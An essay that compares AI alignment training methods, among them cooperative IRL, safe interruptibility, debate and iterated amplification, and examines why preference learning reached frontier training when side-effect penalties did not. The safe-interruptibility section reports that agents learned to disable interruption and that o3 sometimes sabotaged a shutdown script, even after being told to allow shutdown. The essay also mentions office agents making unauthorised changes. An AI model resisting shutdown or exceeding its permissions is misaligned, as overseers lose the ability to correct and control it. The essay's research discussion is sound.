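In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.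 The best policy is therefore for her to choose items that teach the robot her preferences, and for the robot to interpret her choices as teaching.

The first experiment was a navigation task on a grid, with simulated humans and 500 randomly chosen rewards. Robots learned better from demonstrations designed to teach them than from ones that collected the most reward.

Solving such a game exactly is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the standard approach considers every rule the human might follow for turning possible rewards into actions. With five actions and ten possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, and each additional possible reward multiplies that number by five. The paper offers a method that needs less computation, but for years researchers tested the idea only with very few possible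 goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, did badly because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The successful assistant used a network trained to predict both the plan and the player's next actions, and searched ahead using those predictions. With its help, a simulated player needed 179 building actions instead of 245. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

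Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with RLHF, which they considered hard to apply in that setting because a single action, such as a step to the left, is difficult to judge in isolation. They argue that an assistant trained their way has a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear, and less reason to deceive, since its reward depends on the user's real goal and not on the user's approval. Asking such questions would be useful in practice, because many of the office agents in SABench guessed at ambiguous requests instead.

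The method needs a model of the user. In Minecraft, the researchers built one by combining planning with data from 18 recorded sessions with five people. For language models, they only outline an approach, in which one language model plays the user, another judges whether the task is done, and written task descriptions serve as the goals. Developers already have these parts, and OpenAI trained a coding agent with a simulated user. But no leading company is known to train a model to infer a hidden goal in this way.

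### Preferences visible in the state of a room

Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed another way to protect the vase in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If people have been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it, since breaking it would have been easy. The algorithm searches for rewards that would make the histories that could have led to the present state likely. It needs no demonstrations, comparisons or scores, because it learns from the state of the room. In small gridworlds, robots went around the vase even though their written reward didn't mention it.

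The method requires more than any other on the list. It needs a model of how the environment works, the features people might care about, and the length of time they have been acting there. The 2019 version also calculated over every state at every past step. In an online discussion of the work, Shah wrote that slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions would lead to big errors in the inferred reward. He guessed that large-scale IRL would do better, though he expected both to do badly. He cared more about the general point that the state of the world reveals a lot about what people want, and was not offering the method as a replacement for side-effect penalties.

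In 2021 Lindner, Shah and two colleagues replaced the known dynamics with learned ones and trained simulated MuJoCo robots to reproduce a skill from a single state. The method no longer needed a list of states, but it still had to model the past. It is not known to have been used to train a commercial language model. Pretraining also draws on traces people have left behind, since ordinary text is full of evidence about what they care about, but it does not simulate how the text came about.

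### Interrupting an agent safely

Suppose a warehouse robot can work indoors or outdoors, and a person brings it inside whenever it rains. These interruptions reduce the reward it gets for working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside, where nobody interrupts it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a scheme to prevent interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. A person's choice of action temporarily replaces the agent's own, but the agent should still learn the policy it would have learned if nobody ever interrupted it.

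Their paper contains proofs but no experiments. They showed that Q-learning already has the property under suitable conditions, because it values an action by the best that could follow. Sarsa, a close relative, learns from the action actually taken next, so it needs a small modification. Leike and colleagues tested the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in a world with a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

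The guarantee doesn't cover the off-switch world that Turner and colleagues used, because an interruption there removes all future reward instead of overriding an action.

Safe interruptibility needs no world model or list of states, and Q-learning has the property without modification. It could apply wherever a person can take over from an agent. Users often interrupt coding agents, so it should also have some commercial value. Yet no version is known to be part of frontier training, probably because language models are trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which belong to the same family as A2C and don't have the property by default. The problem has meanwhile appeared in language models. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, in a few runs even after an instruction to allow the shutdown.

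### Debate

*AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018), proposes a training method for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's case. A human picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A judge who can't evaluate a chess position can still follow one line of play that the debaters choose, and the debater with the worse position will have trouble finding a line that hides it.

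The first experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. No human took part, and the debaters chose their pixels by searching ahead. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, which makes the game much easier for the honest side than an argument in words.

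If the proposed explanations are right, debate should have been adopted about as widely as RLHF. It works on any text, and it needs no list of states or prediction of what would have happened otherwise. Some of the same people developed both methods at OpenAI, which had put RLHF, but not debate, into its products by 2022.

Christiano thinks the models were too small. In the discussion of his 2023 defence of RLHF, he wrote that he had expected debate and methods that break questions into parts to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. Curie was the second-largest of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, and outsiders estimate that it had about 6.7 billion parameters. A hundred times that is 670 billion, nearly four times the size of the largest GPT-3. This fits his remark that most follow-up work to RLHF did not work well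 on GPT-3 and seems to have started working afterwards. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited for bigger models and spent the time on approaches that work at smaller scale.

Later results are consistent with his view of the timing. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving is now chief scientist, published a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. OpenAI trained a model in 2024 to point out bugs in code for its human raters, which is similar to one side of a debate.

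Model size is a good explanation for why debate wasn't a standard part of training in 2022, but it is a poor one in 2026, because today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-3 and still no company is known to use debate that way. This may be partly because developers have had easier ways to improve their models. Debate is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, and it adds work for little gain when a labeller can simply read two replies and choose. It is useful in the remaining cases, such as a long research argument that no labeller can follow. Customers often can't tell good answers from bad ones in those cases either, so the commercial value of debate is hard to estimate.

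### Iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification* also tries to train a model on questions too hard for a person. The person splits a question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, its copies can answer harder parts, so the person can use them to answer harder questions.

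Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested this in 2018 on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program, rather than a person, split up the puzzles. The model learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers to the hard ones, and took only modestly longer than a model that did see them. The puzzles suited the method well because there is a known way to divide up each one.

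Christiano had hoped for a prototype with language models by about the end of 2018. He later said that this plan and the one for RLHF on text were each about 2.5 times too optimistic. In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea of splitting a task when it used RLHF to train GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised passages and then summarised the summaries, with people judging one step at a time. Agents now commonly hand parts of a job to other agents, but splitting up work is not the same as training a model on the recombined result. No leading company is known to do such training in the form proposed in 2018, though much of what they do is secret.

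### The features side by side

IRL and its cooperative form have separate rows in the table because their requirements differ. The entries in the commercial column are judgements because nobody has measured what most of these methods would earn.

| Method | Inputs fit any domain | Needs a world model or list of states | Commercial value | Crossed scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | Yes, if a person can watch and score | No | Yes | In part |
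| IRL | Only where people can demonstrate the task | Not for text | Yes | In part |
| Cooperative IRL | Only with a suitable set of possible goals | Yes, a model of the user | Yes | No |
| Preferences from the initial state | No | Yes, and at first a list of states | Little | No |
| Safe interruptibility | Yes, if a person can take over | No | Some, for agents | No |
| Debate | Yes, any text | No | Unclear | No |
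| Iterated amplification | Only tasks that divide into parts | No | Unclear | No |

None of the six has crossed scales fully, unless preference learning itself counts as IRL.

To be used in frontier AI training, a method apparently must work without listing every state, because no computer can list all possible texts. This requirement doesn't rule out cooperative IRL, the initial-state method or side-effect penalties. All three began with exact calculations over small sets of states, but researchers later found versions of each that learn an approximation.

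The evidence that needing a world model keeps a method out of frontier training is weaker. The two methods that were partly adopted don't need one when applied to text, and the two that do need one were not adopted, as the computational explanation predicts. But a language model can now simulate a user with fairly little compute, so cooperative IRL faces a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2016. If it enters standard training, that will show that needing a world model delays adoption but doesn't prevent it.

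A method can reach frontier training without an input that fits every domain. Program-checked rewards are now a standard part of that training, though they work only where a program can check the answer. A method evidently has to fit something that companies want language models to do, and mathematics and code are enough. Debate, TAMER and safe interruptibility all have broad inputs and modest computing needs but did not reach frontier training, so those two properties together are not sufficient.

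Commercial value is the hardest of the three to assess. No method with plainly little commercial value has reached frontier training, which weakly supports the idea that it is a requirement. But in 2017 it was far from obvious that comparing video clips would be worth money, and people who now call preference learning valuable already know that it sold. A better coding assistant would also be valuable, and cooperative IRL might lead to one, yet it has not been adopted. Commercial value can explain adoption only if someone estimates it before knowing which methods companies adopted.

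The awkward cases also fit poorly with existing practice when companies were choosing methods for their first chatbots. Debate needed larger models than anyone had, IRL had to compete with plain imitation, and safe interruptibility could be used without modification only with a kind of learning algorithm that the companies weren't using. Preference learning worked with the models of the time, did better than imitation alone, and supplied a score that any reinforcement learning algorithm could use. None of the three proposed explanations includes fit with existing practice. It suits these cases well, but it comes from looking at them after the outcome was known.

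## What one success and one failure can show

The explanations about inputs, commercial value and computation have the same weakness. Anyone who proposes them today already knows that preference learning succeeded, and can look for features it has that side-effect penalties lack. They will almost always find one, whether or not that feature affected the outcome.

### How the outcome shapes the story

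A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by picking cases by their outcome. The best-known kind is *survivorship bias*, where the failures can no longer be seen. Jerker Denrell studied it among companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). People can observe only the companies that survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Risky practices can therefore look profitable even if they make no difference to the average company.

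Suppose 100 companies gamble and 100 play safe. Half of the gamblers gain $10 million and half lose $10 million, while the safe companies break even, so gambling makes no difference on average. If the losers then go bankrupt, a survey of the remaining companies will show that gamblers gained $10 million each and safe companies gained nothing.

Denrell told Stanford GSB (2004) that people also describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out, calling it visionary after a success and reckless after a failure. Christiano recalled in 2023 that he had considered starting the preference work with a program in place of human judges, but that Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use real people from the start. This now looks like good judgement because the experiment worked, but it would look hasty if the contractors' answers had been too inconsistent to learn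 from.

Failed attempts to learn from human judgement are also easy to forget. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016. One trained the controller of an artificial limb, and another used preferences to control a dialogue system in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. All ten were meant to learn from human judgement, which is supposed to be the input that fits any domain, although some of the experiments used a program in place of a person. None of their algorithms is known to train a commercial chatbot.

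Tracing the method's history backwards hides these branches, because at every step the historian picks the earlier work that led to the method's success. From InstructGPT, the line runs back through summaries, GPT-2 and Atari to the small experiments of 2012. But at the end of 2017, preference learning had worked on games and simulated robots, and its one trial on text had gone badly enough for Christiano to shelve it.

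Whether each method counts as a success also depends on how broadly one defines it. If "side-effect penalty" covers any penalty on deviation from a baseline, the penalty for drifting from the original language model counts, and both methods reached frontier training. If preference learning has to include the 2017 ensemble and its way of choosing clips, neither method did.

A list made before the outcome was known avoids part of the problem. Krakovna and colleagues provide one in their discussion of human oversight as an alternative to penalties. They cite three papers on inverse reinforcement learning, two on demonstrations and three on human feedback, and don't single out any of the eight as the likely winner. Only the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues has fully crossed scales. One in eight is 12.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. That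 range assumes the eight were independent attempts, which they weren't, since several share authors and ideas.

*When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, recommends that, where luck matters a lot, people study companies that did well but not exceptionally, because these companies probably took fewer risks and owe more of their success to skill. By that reasoning, TAMER and inverse reinforcement learning, which companies adopted in part, could be more informative than RLHF. The advice applies only loosely here, since nobody has measured how much luck affects which training methods spread.

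### Two illustrations

The numbers in both of these examples are invented.

Suppose that 12 small-scale methods each have a 5% chance of reaching frontier training, whatever their traits. The chance that at least one succeeds is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), and the chance that exactly one succeeds is 34%. A single success would therefore be unsurprising, and people would still write about what made that method special, even though its traits had not affected its chance. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. If each method had a 1% chance, the chance of any success would be only 11%.

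In the other example, someone compares one winner with one loser on six traits. Half of all methods have each trait, independently of the other traits and of success. For any one trait, the chance that the winner has it and the loser lacks it is ½ × ½, or ¼. The chance that this happens for none of the six is (¾)⁶, or 18%. So in 82% of comparisons, the winner has at least one trait the loser lacks, which could be mistaken for the reason it won. The chance of finding three or more such traits is 17%. Someone who looked at 12 traits would find three on average.

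Including more failures makes such accidents rarer. With five losers instead of one, the chance that the winner has a trait that all the losers lack falls from 82% to 9%. This is the main benefit of comparing preference learning with several other methods. But adding traits removes much of that benefit. With five losers and 20 traits instead of six, the chance rises to 27%. Fit with existing practice is an added trait, because it came up only after a comparison of the methods.

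These examples show that one success and one failure are weak evidence for any particular explanation, not that preference learning won by luck. Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on which method succeeded. For example, relative reachability gives an apology and an insult of the same length the same penalty, which anyone could have worked out from the formula in 2018. Knowing the outcome may have influenced which calculations people thought of doing, but it doesn't change the results.

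### What people said beforehand

Predictions are a partial remedy, because nobody can fit a prediction to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But they only help if people wrote them down at the time.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that since 2015 he had thought it simpler to train an AI on people's evaluations of its actions than to define properties such as low impact formally. If he saw this contrast in 2015, he identified the important difference between the two methods before either had been tested at scale. But he was recalling it eight years later, while defending the method that had succeeded. His account is more credible because he published a first post on the approach in 2015 and because he also recalled some predictions that had turned out badly, such as his timetable for language models. Still, thinking an approach is simpler is different from predicting that companies will adopt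 it.

In their 2017 preference paper, Christiano and colleagues said they wanted a method that worked for tasks where people could recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They also wanted it to be usable by non-experts, scale to large problems and need little feedback. The first two aims are close to the explanation about inputs. They didn't mention revenue, or whether the method has to know what would have happened otherwise. They were also describing what they believed their own method could do, so the list is not an independent forecast.

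The best early source for the computational explanation is the 2019 SafeLife paper, in which Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before use in large, changing state spaces. They said measures based on reachability are especially difficult when events are random, because the agent almost never sees the same state twice. They also thought a full simulation of the environment was suitable for scoring an agent but not for training it, and suggested that agents might learn approximate simulators instead. The obstacle they described was real, but AUP overcame it in SafeLife the following year and still did not reach frontier training. In the same passage, Wainwright and Eckersley cited the preference paper as a promising way to teach agents human values, including conservation, without predicting which approach would succeed.

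Habryka also expressed doubts in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *April 2019* (2019). He recommended $30,000 for Turner because he admired how Turner went about research, and wrote that he was not endorsing impact measures. He doubted that such measures would bring much progress, but he didn't trust his own view enough to act on it, so he relied on other researchers, several of whom were excited about Turner's work. Without their support, he wrote, he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches, and would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. His doubts were about what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and he made no prediction about commercial training. Well-informed people therefore disagreed in 2019, and quoting only the doubter would again be selecting evidence by outcome.

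The closest thing to a forecast appeared in the thread that Turner started in response, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One contributor thought that such penalties might work well in toy models but would be hard or impossible to use in the real world, because what counts as a side effect there is too complex to capture. Another suspected that a workable penalty would need about as much human input as learning people's values, so "one could just do value learning" instead. The second contributor called this an impression rather than a belief.

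Both fit what happened, but neither gives any of the three usual explanations. Their objection was that a penalty can't separate the changes that matter from those that don't unless people supply that knowledge. Turner's list in the same thread did include commercial pressure and the cost of computation, so people had also raised those reasons by 2019. The thread also quotes Rohin Shah's newsletter of March 2019, in which he argued that it would be hard for a penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI useful. He expected a penalty that achieved the first two to make the AI much less useful.

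A third contributor proposed testing whether the objections were fatal by trying the penalties on something larger than a gridworld, such as Atari games. If the measures could not separate important changes from trivial ones, agents would have to give up a lot of performance to be safe. Testing AUP in SafeLife was roughly this experiment, and the AUP agent earned clearly less reward than an ordinary agent in only one of the four tasks. That counts somewhat against the pessimists, but SafeLife has nothing like the moving air molecules and waste heat that they thought would overwhelm a penalty in the real world.

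None of this shows how common each opinion was, because Turner had asked specifically for reasons to be pessimistic. Anyone looking back for early predictions will also tend to notice the ones that came true.

### What else was different

The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to their algorithms. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome, and comparing two cases can't separate their effects.

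Preference learning had more staff than AUP. Christiano recalled that Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and when Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, Leike took over from him. The work could continue when a leader left. AUP depended much more on Turner, who was in the third year of his doctorate when he applied for the grant and supported himself by teaching. In about 2020 he wrote that he broadly agreed with the pessimism about using AUP in practice, but not with pessimism about the value of the research, and that he might change direction after his doctorate.

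The role of money is harder to assess. InstructGPT needed about 40 contractors, and Turner's $30,000 would not have paid for anything similar. But the researchers estimated that an Atari run in 2017 cost less than $100 in computing and labels, so a large budget doesn't explain the first success. A lack of money also doesn't easily explain why relative reachability stayed in gridworlds, since Krakovna's group worked at DeepMind.

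Christiano and Irving also worked at the company that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. They could test preference learning on those models as soon as they existed, while a university group would have had to wait for access. This early access mattered a lot because preference learning on text needed a good pretrained model.

Timing may have mattered just as much. Language models good enough to use preference learning arrived about two years after the method did. Side-effect penalties make most sense for agents that edit files and run commands, and such agents became common products only several years after the main papers on penalties. By then developers had established ways of training models, and Turner had finished his doctorate. If capable software agents had arrived before capable chatbots, developers might have tried the penalties first.

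Some of these differences may have resulted from success rather than caused it. OpenAI put more people on preference learning after the 2017 experiments went well, and a method that keeps producing good results usually attracts staff and money.

Talent alone is a poor explanation, because Miljan Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote both founding papers, the preference paper (six authors) and the relative reachability paper (five authors). Prasad Tadepalli co-wrote the 2012 paper on comparing short clips and, years later, the main papers on AUP. Krakovna and Laurent Orseau read drafts of the preference paper, and Leike commented on drafts of theirs. Wainwright worked on SafeLife and then on InstructGPT. The people behind the penalties evidently knew about preference learning and could do that kind of research. But the two founding papers had different lead authors, and neither lists who contributed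 what, so the skill or persistence of particular people could still have mattered.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing evidence is a serious attempt to train a modern agent with a side-effect penalty. Researchers could take a pretrained agent that edits files and sends messages, and train three copies. One would learn from the task reward alone, and another from the task reward minus an AUP penalty. The third would learn from the task reward plus the score from a reward model, trained on comparisons of the agent's runs by people who see how each run changed the files.

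The teams working on the second and third copies should get the same amount of computing and working hours, including time spent labelling and tuning the penalty. A separate group should write the test tasks and include kinds of damage that neither team has seen. The penalty team would have to choose the penalty's weight without access to the hidden score, which Krakovna's group had in the gridworlds. Researchers should compare the copies at similar rates of task completion.

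The number of test runs would be manageable. In SABench, office agents made unauthorised changes in about 15% of runs. Researchers would need about 690 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10%. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because results can vary a lot between training runs.

Researchers should write down beforehand what each result would mean, for example:

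| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The penalty works when researchers can copy the environment, but not when a model has to predict the effect of doing nothing | Lack of a world model |
| The penalty prevents damage to files but not harmful messages | Inputs, because the recorded state leaves out the people affected |
| The penalty works once it gets as much staff time and tuning as preference learning | Unequal effort |
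| The penalty fails even for files, with an exact copy of the environment and equal effort | A fault in the formula itself |

One failed test of a side-effect penalty would not show that the method can't work, since the first attempt at preference learning on text failed too. The team would have to find out why the penalty failed and try again, as OpenAI did with preference learning, using better language models.

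The trial could not test the commercial explanation directly. If the penalty worked and was inexpensive to run, but companies that knew about it still didn't use it, lack of demand would become a more likely explanation. Companies could provide some of this evidence now by disclosing whether they have tried such a penalty and, if they stopped, why. Researchers could also list the small-scale methods of 2026, including debate, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and AUP, rate each one's inputs, computing needs and likely revenue, and check in five years which had reached frontier training. Choosing the methods and traits in advance would prevent researchers from picking them to fit the outcome.
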